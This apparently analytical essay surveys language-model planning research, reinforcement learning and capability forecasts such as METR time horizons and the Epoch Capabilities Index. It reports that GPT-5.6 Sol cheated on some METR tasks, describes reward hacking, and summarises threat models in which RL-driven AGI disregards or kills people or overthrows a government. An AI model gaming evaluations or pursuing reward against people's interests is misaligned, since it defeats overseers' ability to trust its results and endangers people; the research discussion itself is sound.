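In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on those abilities. They consider even spectacular results in mathematics a poor guide to how soon AI will transform most other work.

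*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the similar possibility that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, the safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the more alarming conclusion that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. All of these views allow for rapid progress on testable tasks. They differ largely on how much those tasks matter and how many other tasks people can make testable.

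METR's *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) compared automatic tests with human judgement on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the passing changes that METR reviewed was ready for a project to accept. The changes had problems such as missing documentation, too few tests of their own or untidy code, and METR estimated that fixing them would take 20 to 30 minutes on average. The figures are out of date, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025 and is far behind current models, but they show that even in software, where RL has good rewards, a test can leave out much of what makes work useful.

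Mathematics has a similar gap, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that anyone can learn from it. OpenAI has promised to improve the citations and explanations in its future papers. Alpöge released no readable paper, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians would find many new uses, some practical, for the ideas in OpenAI's papers once they understood them. The companies may have put speed first, so this isn't good evidence that their models can't explain mathematics well. But RL that rewards only correctness doesn't train a model to write clear proofs.

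None of this shows that the gap is growing. That would take repeated measurements of both kinds of task on a common scale, and it is hard to compare better business plans with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The gap could also grow while open-ended work improves quickly, if mathematics improves faster. Many open-ended jobs also have checkable parts. A program can check whether a wedding budget adds up and whether the hall has enough seats, so RL can help with those parts even if nobody can write a test for whether the guests will enjoy themselves.

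## How well language models plan

Researchers can test simple kinds of planning exactly, because a program can check whether a sequence of actions is possible and reaches its goal. More complex planning, such as for a wedding, is hard to test.

### Three blocks and a goal

In classical planning, the agent knows the full initial state, and each action has one predictable result. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) defines a problem by its possible states, its actions, an initial state and one or more goal states. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state.

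In Blocksworld, the best-known example, a robot hand rearranges blocks. It can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The action "stack A on B" has two preconditions: the hand is holding A, and nothing is on B. Its effects are that A is on B, the hand is empty and B is no longer clear. The shortest plan has six actions:

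1. lift C off A
2. put C on the table
3. pick up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick up A
6. stack A on B

Pursuing one part of the goal at a time doesn't work well here. If the robot puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, A is stuck at the bottom of the pile.

Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, but ten blocks have nearly 59 million. Conventional planners therefore use a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and explore the states with the lowest estimates first. One old heuristic, h_add, ignores anything that actions undo. It counts two actions for getting B onto C (pick up B, stack it) and three for getting A onto B (lift C, pick up A, stack it), for a total of five. The shortest plan actually takes six, because the hand has to put C down before it can pick up anything else. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When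 Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that h_add ranked problems in nearly the same order as the length of their shortest plan, with an average correlation of 0.93 across three types of problem.

### From total failure to rivalling the planners

In 2023 Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues found that language models planned poorly, even on problems that conventional planners solve easily. The models also struggled to correct their own plans, and writing out a chain of thought helped only a little, according to the summary of this research in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026). Kambhampati also argued on theoretical grounds that "a system that takes constant time to produce the next token" can't be doing principled reasoning on its own (quoted in *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). Hard problems should take longer than easy ones, but a language model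 does about the same amount of computation for every token.

Reasoning models weaken this objection because they can write more tokens for harder problems. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) call the o1 family a major advance in planning. But the early reasoning models didn't match conventional planners, and they used far more computation.

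The best language models have since caught up with conventional planners. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, the test researchers had commonly used, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans take more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

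Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name in each problem with a random string. This prevents a model from using learned associations with words like "block" or "truck", but doesn't affect a conventional planner.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
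| LAMA (standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the competition winner on normal problems and nearly matched it on disguised ones. It often recognized four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. But in the four it never recognized, it lost only seven problems in total. Newer models have come out since, so the best ones can probably do better now.

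Gemini 3.1 Pro gained most of its overall lead in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. But it solved only 16 of the 45 problems in Rovers, which involves scheduling robots on Mars, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. It also trailed in Sokoban, a puzzle in which pushing a box into a corner can make the goal impossible to reach. In Blocksworld, the model often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up, which always works and requires almost no search. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest one. Planners also need much less hardware. They ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

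Other tests show that weaker models still depend heavily on familiar words. When Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed the terms in small Blocksworld problems, the share their language model solved fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed or impossible actions.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, suggest that planning involves two separate abilities. One is checking individual steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is judging the problem as a whole, such as whether a goal can still be reached or what must happen on the way to it. They tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions and compared statistical explanations of the answers. The best explanation multiplies the two abilities, so strength in one can't make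 up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance of getting the steps right and a 20% chance of judging the whole correctly would answer 19% of such questions correctly.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. Telling the models to keep files of visited states and dead ends, as a search program would, usually didn't help either. The finding may not hold for much larger models, but it fits Gemini's results. Gemini did well where one routine solves every problem and less well in Sokoban, where a player has to notice that a position has become unsolvable.

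### What RL adds to planning

GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump probably came from training GPT-5 to reason. That is plausible, but OpenAI may have changed many other things between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues isolated it in a much simpler system. They treated planning as finding a path through a graph, in which each node is a state (such as an arrangement of blocks) and each link is a legal move. They trained a tiny one-layer language model to imitate example paths, then applied RL, and tested the model on pairs of start and target nodes absent from its training data.

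They proved that imitation makes the model copy the frequencies in its examples, assuming that its choice depends only on the current node and the target. If eight of the ten example paths that pass through node M on the way to T go next to P, the model will choose P 80% of the time. If no example passes through M on the way to T, training doesn't determine what the model does there. The model also doesn't learn to join paths, so its examples may include a route from A to B and another from B to C without it learning that it can get from A to C.

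The simplest form of RL, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, has the same training formula as imitating the model's own correct paths. RL does better because the examples keep changing as the model improves and finds correct paths that weren't in the original data. But its paths become less and less varied, even after it solves every training problem. Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point preserves some variety but can reduce accuracy. Q-learning, the older method behind DQN, estimates the value of each possible next step and can keep the variety, but it needed rewards for intermediate steps to work properly. The same patterns appeared on a graph of Blocksworld moves. This clearly explains how RL can extend a model's abilities, though the network studied had only one layer and was far simpler than GPT-5.

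A larger experiment found that the same process can happen without anyone setting out to do RL. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens when people post a chatbot's good answers online and developers train the next model on them. The researchers gave Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, 1,000 problems in each of three domains. A program discarded the failures, and the researchers trained the next version on the correct solutions from every version so far, keeping only the shortest plan when several versions had solved the same problem. They then repeated these steps with the new version.

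After five rounds, the final model solved 196% more problems than the original in Blocksworld and Sokoban and 401% more in Rovers. The original model's Blocksworld plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of the final model's had up to 35. Its reasoning didn't get noticeably longer. Corrêa and colleagues also proved that the procedure is a special case of REINFORCE, a classic RL algorithm, with users' choices about what to share acting as the reward.

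However, they tested each version on the problems that supplied its training examples. If a model solved a hard problem once by luck, the next version trained on the solution and could repeat it. Some of the gain may therefore come from memorization rather than skill. The longer plans suggest that the model learned more than memorized solutions, but new problems would have been a better test.

### Leaving the search to a program

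A language model can write a program that finds a plan, rather than write the plan itself. Chen and colleagues had models write a Python policy for each of ten domains, using the domain's rules and two small example problems. At each step, the policy picks from a list of legal actions, and the surrounding software replaces any illegal choice with a random legal one. Any plan that reaches the goal is therefore valid, but the program may never reach the goal.

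These policies solved 563 of 900 problems, compared with 557 for LAMA. They solved all 90 problems in each of six domains and none in Sokoban or Floortile. Chen and colleagues then had the models write heuristics as well, and added search in domains where it had worked better on small practice problems, which raised the total to 630. The policies were often wasteful, and some of their delivery plans had 100 times the total action cost of LAMA's.

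*GenePlan* (2026) used GPT-4o models to revise planning programs repeatedly, keeping the better ones. The resulting programs averaged 0.91 on a measure of plan quality where 1 is best, compared with 0.93 for the conventional planner Fast Downward. Removing meaningful names badly hurt the models' ability to write working programs. Chen and colleagues, however, were surprised to find that removing such names sometimes helped.

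A language model can also leave the planning to a conventional planner and only translate a person's request into the planner's formal language. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video-game testers had written informally, and each model translated more than 92% of them correctly. This division of labour is sensible when someone has already described the possible actions formally. The planner guarantees that the plan is valid, but the plan can be for the wrong goal if the translation is wrong.

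The most ambitious hybrid is an attempt to replace RL. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) test whether a coding agent can skip trial-and-error training by reading a simulator's source code. They gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the code for video games and control tasks. The agent worked out the rules, wrote a program to play, tested it and revised it. The finished program then played without the language model. Like Dreamer 4, the system used its world model only before play.

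In 15 of 16 tasks, the programs beat standard RL methods that don't use a world model. In DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and open a door, Codex needed 1,789 practice steps to reach the target score, while DreamerV3, an earlier version of Dreamer 4, needed 400,000. In a StarCraft battle, the program had some units retreat whenever an enemy came within 2.8 map units and had others attack one target together. Codex did worse when movement had to be precise. DreamerV3 did better on the harder two-legged walking tasks. In tests with fixed datasets, the programs averaged 59.9 on simulated running and hopping, compared with 80.6 for the best RL method.

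These results show that RL may no longer be necessary for each new task, at least when the rules are available as code. No one has such code for a hospital or a market. OpenAI also used RL to train GPT-6 Astra itself, so the results don't show that AI can do without it. The model had probably also read a great deal about these well-known games.

### Plans that models don't write down

Reasoning models write most of their planning out as text, but a model might also plan internally while it produces a single token. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such plans in rhymes in 2025, as Maar and colleagues recount. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed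 this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This changed the middle of the line as well as its last word, so the model seems to have chosen the ending first and written towards it.

That study covered a few examples and one closed model. Maar and colleagues tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in a model's activity between lines with two different rhymes, then added it at one point near the end of the first line. The models usually switched to the new rhyme, and the words leading up to it changed too. Maar and colleagues conclude that even small models plan in this way.

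Later experiments give reasons for caution. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it represents a later word in advance and that representation shapes the words leading up to it. They found such planning in very short phrases. Asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model internally represented "accountant" and therefore wrote "an" instead of "a". Smaller models often got the article wrong. In couplets, however, the larger Qwen models chose a rhyme in advance but rarely wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. When the researchers switched the chosen rhyme, the model's new line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did.

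Ma and Rui (2026) found in *Where's the Plan?* that the coming rhyme could be read from larger models' activity at the line break, but that most models didn't use it there. Replacing this activity redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where it worked in 63% of attempts at the most effective layer. Other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, relied throughout on the rhyming word at the end of the first line. Steering a model at that word, as Maar and colleagues sometimes did, may therefore change the cue for the rhyme rather than a plan.

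Rhymes show whether a model plans internally, but not how many steps ahead. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured this with a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model has to name the first node on the branch that ends at a given target. Because it must answer immediately, it can only do this reliably by tracing the whole branch internally. A tiny model trained from scratch managed three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off and only examples in its prompt, managed seven. Models trained to write out each step instead solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates.

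The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Models trained on five-step problems could then solve eight-step ones, but models trained directly on eight-step problems never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small models handled at least 15 steps after training on a mix of short and long problems. As with GRPO, a model apparently needs to succeed on some easier problems before it can learn harder ones.

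Hanna and Ameisen suggest that RL might encourage more internal planning. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" sees the correct "an" before predicting the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake, as it would in RL. This is a hypothesis, and RL also lets models plan in writing, which has so far worked much better than planning internally.

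## What each outcome would mean for capability forecasts

Planning tests measure what a model can do at the time of the test. A forecast also requires an estimate of how fast that ability is changing, and the three interpretations of the return of planning, reinforcement learning and reasoning imply different rates.

If RL is only a training stage, adding it should give models a one-time boost, and progress should then return to roughly its old pace. If RL, planning or search becomes the main source of ability, progress should speed up and stay faster for as long as developers can keep scaling up RL. Progress would also be more uneven, because it would depend on which tasks have reliable rewards that are easy to obtain. Forecasters would then need to look at each field separately and find out who is building training environments for it.

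A replacement would make the chart much less useful. An agent that learned only from experience, or planned with a learned world model, would probably start far below the leading language models on most tests, and might improve in a small laboratory that few people were watching. Nobody could predict from the trend in language models' scores when it would overtake them.

### A step and a steeper slope

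The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Indexes of this kind estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together. For a mathematics index on the same scale, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the formula

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

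where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.2 (both numbers are invented). A model at 140 would answer it correctly 12% of the time, a model at 150 half the time and a model at 160 88% of the time. This puts an old model and a new one on one scale even if they never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take.

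Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini onwards. The older line rises 6 points a year and the newer one 14, a rate that has now lasted for two years. The newer line also started nearly 5 points above the older one when o1-mini came out in September 2024, a one-time jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

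Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026 with a score of 174, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted about 168 for the same week, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore at the top of the expected range, about five months ahead of the line. This could be the start of a further acceleration, but a single score inside the interval is weak evidence for one.

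In April Epoch AI had tested the change of pace more carefully, by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data set and checking how well they predicted the rest. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, although several accelerating curves did nearly as well. All three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL has good rewards. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five tries to submit working code for an unusual problem, without tools, and progress on it didn't speed up. That is what one would expect if the gains depend on what developers train for, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

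### Did reasoning models cause the change?

The timing fits less well than the two lines suggest. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for the date when the ECI trend changed and found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. With so few record-setting models, that date could easily be off by several months, but the scores also give reason to doubt the timing. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning gained 11 points, from Claude 3 Opus at 126.5 to GPT-4.5 at 137.6, which is close to the reasoning models' pace.

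GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. Models labelled "non-reasoning" may also have been trained with RL. Even so, something other than long chains of thought seems to have sped up progress in 2024. Epoch AI points out that developers began to use more RL, more inference compute and written reasoning within a few months of each other, so the trend can't separate their effects.

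The change of slope is therefore good evidence that progress got faster, but only moderate evidence that RL was the reason. It also counts against the idea that reasoning training gave only a one-time boost.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures ability by how long a task takes a skilled person. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that can be written as

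chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and β = 1, an agent would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, although it is often read that way. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't cover whole jobs. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times are more like new contractors than employees who know the project.

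The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to METR's January revision of the measure (METR, 2026). In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. The newest figures come from a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

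The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with different estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The older set of tasks had also become too easy for the best models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the set's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, but endorsed none of these estimates.

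The difficulty of a tenfold increase in time horizon also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's estimates put GPT-4 near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range and o1 just above it, so part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from models crossing that range. This can't explain the rapid growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily with human time above 30 minutes.

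The November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This unevenness is expected if rewards drive progress. But two tasks are a small sample, and the results don't show a rate of change, so models could be improving quickly at judgement from a low start.

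### How soon a new method might arrive

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that human-level AI isn't necessarily far off even if language models are a dead end. People who think they are a dead end often conclude that it must be. Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more.

The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at a method at a random moment in its life. There is then a 25% chance that it is in the last quarter of its life, in which case its remaining life is at most a third of its present age. In general, a method of age a lasts at least another t years with probability

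a / (a + t).

Alexander dates language models to 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind them. At nine years old, they have a 9/12 chance of lasting another three years, so the chance that something supersedes them is 25% within three years, rising to 50% within nine. People who believe in language models often give similar dates for human-level AI, so on this argument someone sceptical of the method has little reason to expect a long wait.

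The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as the method. Alexander's list of landmarks offers several candidates.

| Method, with Alexander's date | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and longer thinking (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformers and language models (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
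| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander considers the two middle rows and argues that human-level AI will probably keep neural networks and deep learning, since LeCun, for example, objects only to language models. But V-JEPA 2 also uses transformers. If LeCun is right, the new method might share so much with the old one that the timeline for transformers is the wrong one to use.

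The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is also doubtful. People ask when language models will be superseded because the models are doing very well and attracting huge investment, so 2026 is hardly a random year to ask. It isn't clear whether this makes the estimate too short or too long.

Research effort has grown quickly too. If we measured a method's age in research effort instead of years, and effort doubled every three years, the 25% point for language models would move from three years to about 13 months, and the 50% point from nine years to less than three. Alexander thinks the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas usually cancels out the growth in researchers, so the time between advances stays about constant. He still expects a shorter wait than the rule implies, partly because AI systems will help with the search.

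More importantly, a successor to language models might not reach human-level AI either. RL agents gave way to language models around 2020 without anyone reaching it. If each new method had an even chance of getting there, the 25% would fall to about one in eight. That is still far too high to ignore, so Alexander's practical conclusion holds, though the number itself deserves little weight.

### Whether developers would switch only when scaling stalls

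Alexander adds that new methods have mattered in the past because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped turning compute into results efficiently. While language models keep improving, the leading laboratories won't risk changing methods. If progress stalls, they will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and then scaling will resume where it left off. The best forecast is therefore to extend the current trend, whether or not language models can sustain it.

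The shift to reasoning models fits this fairly well. When OpenAI couldn't scale up pretraining much further, it turned to RL, and the ECI kept rising. The shift from RL to language models around 2020 fits badly, because game-playing agents were still setting records when researchers left them for something more versatile. Researchers could likewise leave language models for a more versatile method while language models were still improving.

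The switch also doesn't have to come from the leading laboratories. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs raised money while language models were improving faster than ever.

The "few months" estimate also looks optimistic. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, and Alexander attributes most of that to building up computing power that now exists. But much of the delay for the current alternatives has other causes. Sutton and Javed expect to need a couple of years just to combine their methods for continual learning, and LeCun published the plan behind AMI Labs in 2022. If language models stalled before any alternative was ready, the trend could stay flat for years.

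### A sudden jump or a gradual takeover

Byrnes expects a new method to make AI progress faster than the current trend. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that brain-like AI could reach human level with about one gaming graphics card, even for training, and with a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. Once such a system did anything impressive, it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better and faster than people at essentially everything. A team of 300 would complete thirty person-years of research in five or six weeks. *AI 2027*, by contrast, assumes that getting language models across the same gap would take millions of person-years.

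If Byrnes is right, the ECI and METR's horizon would give almost no warning of human-level AI. Byrnes estimated, without much confidence, that it was probably 5 to 25 years away. The compute figure depends on Byrnes's own view of what the brain computes, and the research figure depends on the belief that intelligence has a simple core. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier.

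A common reply is that language models will have automated a great deal of work before any brain-like AI appears, so it would have less left to change. Go offers a precedent, because strong programs existed before AlphaGo. By 2013 Crazy Stone could beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start, and AlphaGo's tree search came from programs of that generation. A brain-like AI would likewise arrive when companies already used AI for research and people had some experience of controlling it.

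But the example also supports Byrnes's view. AlphaGo won all but one of its 495 test games against other programs, and three years after Crazy Stone's win it beat Lee Sedol with no head start. The older programs made the jump less surprising in hindsight, but they gave Go professionals little warning of it. Earlier automation can reduce how much a new method changes when it arrives, but the method can still arrive suddenly.

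Language models might also discover the new method themselves, which would make it part of the existing trend. Byrnes doubts this and expects them to be helpful tools, like software libraries. This view looks less plausible than it did in 2025. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading that work goes beyond what a software library does, although Anthropic decides what counts as leading.

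Byrnes explained why nobody had found the core of intelligence by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed unproved despite a $1 million prize and might still have a short, elegant proof. The proof that arrived in November 2026 supports the idea that a problem can go unsolved for a very long time and then be solved. But the proof was long, and a language model did much of the work.

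### How earlier forecasts turned out

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown real RL, which rewards actual success instead of human approval, on a language model at scale in an open-ended domain. That was a fair description of the public evidence, but OpenAI released o1-preview about five weeks later. Karpathy's point about open-ended domains has held up much better than the rest of his claim, since o1's rewards came mostly from problems with checkable answers. The episode shows that published research can be well behind what laboratories are doing.

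Epoch AI made a more testable forecast in May 2025. It expected RL compute to catch up with total training compute within about a year. After that, RL could grow only as fast as compute overall, roughly fourfold a year, and gains in reasoning might slow. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted in early 2026 that METR's trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of spending.

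No slowdown has appeared so far. The ECI record rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. The reasoning behind the forecast may still be sound, because nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether RL has caught up with pretraining there. More efficient RL, better base models or AI help with research could also have offset a slowdown in compute. The second forecast has another year to run.

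The boldest of these forecasts was *A Bear Case* (2025), in which Thane Ruthenis expected that no known way of improving language models would lead to human-level AI. Ruthenis predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. On the ECI, GPT-5 gained 12.4 points in five months, while GPT-4.5 had gained 11.4 in two years. But Ruthenis was thinking of a GPT-5 with far more pretraining, and suspected that OpenAI would give the name to a different kind of model. It did, since GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Ruthenis underestimated how much progress could come without more pretraining.

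Ruthenis also thought language models were as bad at staying on target through long, complex tasks as they had been in the days of GPT-3.5, which is hard to reconcile with a time horizon of a working week. Ruthenis doubted that longer chains of thought would "lead to math being solved", but said the other predictions might be invalid if they did. Mathematics as a whole isn't solved, but that exception surely applies after the results of 2026.

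Of Ruthenis's predictions, the one that RL would not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" has done best, and a forecaster who relied on it alone would have done rather well. METR's judgement tasks support it, as does the small transfer from mathematics to other fields in experiments on open models. It is also the prediction that matters most for how uneven capabilities will be across domains.

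Ruthenis, like Byrnes, expected a different approach to succeed eventually, and guessed it would take 5 to 15 years. Neither treats scepticism about language models as a reason to relax.

### Current timelines

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay published by Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, lists four paths from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence: larger models and more data, technological paradigm shifts, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. This puts paradigm shifts after AGI, whereas LeCun and Byrnes think AGI itself needs one. If Genewein's order is right, AGI systems would be available to look for the new methods.

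Patel's recent change of mind depends on that possibility. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was mathematics, where models have been very good at connecting ideas from different areas and trying them persistently. Patel argues that these abilities suit AI research even better, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change improves its models. Patel adds that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas they already had.

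AI may already be speeding up progress at AI companies. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that progress on one benchmark index had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence.

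The analogy with mathematics is weakest where research requires judgement. A proof checker can verify a proof in minutes, but testing a new training method may require an expensive run, so someone has to choose which methods to test. AI research also involves designing good evaluations, one of the tasks on which METR's staff found the models' work useless. For Patel's schedule to hold, RL would have to work for such tasks, or AI companies would have to manage without them.

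In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI researchers could keep making rapid progress with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil had thought AGI would take another three decades. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RL from human feedback, says in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that the current path has a one-in-three chance of producing, within a year, superintelligence able to overthrow a government.

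Some of these views will be testable soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. RL from scratch did best in games, and a learned world model ought to help most with handling cloth, so the kind of system that first succeeds at each task will help test these views.

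## How more reinforcement learning and search would change what systems aim for

The method that first produces AGI will influence what it aims for. Byrnes, who doubts that language models will lead to AGI, argued in July 2026 that the main alternatives are far more dangerous. If an AGI chooses its actions mainly by reinforcement learning or by searching for plans, he expects it to do whatever scores well and to be indifferent to people, even killing them if that helped. He has in mind projects such as Ineffable Intelligence, Oak Lab and AMI Labs. He mostly exempts current language models, because he thinks they get most of their behaviour from imitation.

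### A reward is a piece of code

Programmers can convey their intentions to an RL agent only by writing a program that calculates its reward. Training on that reward sometimes produces a chess strategy that nobody had thought of, and sometimes produces reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward in a way the programmers did not intend.

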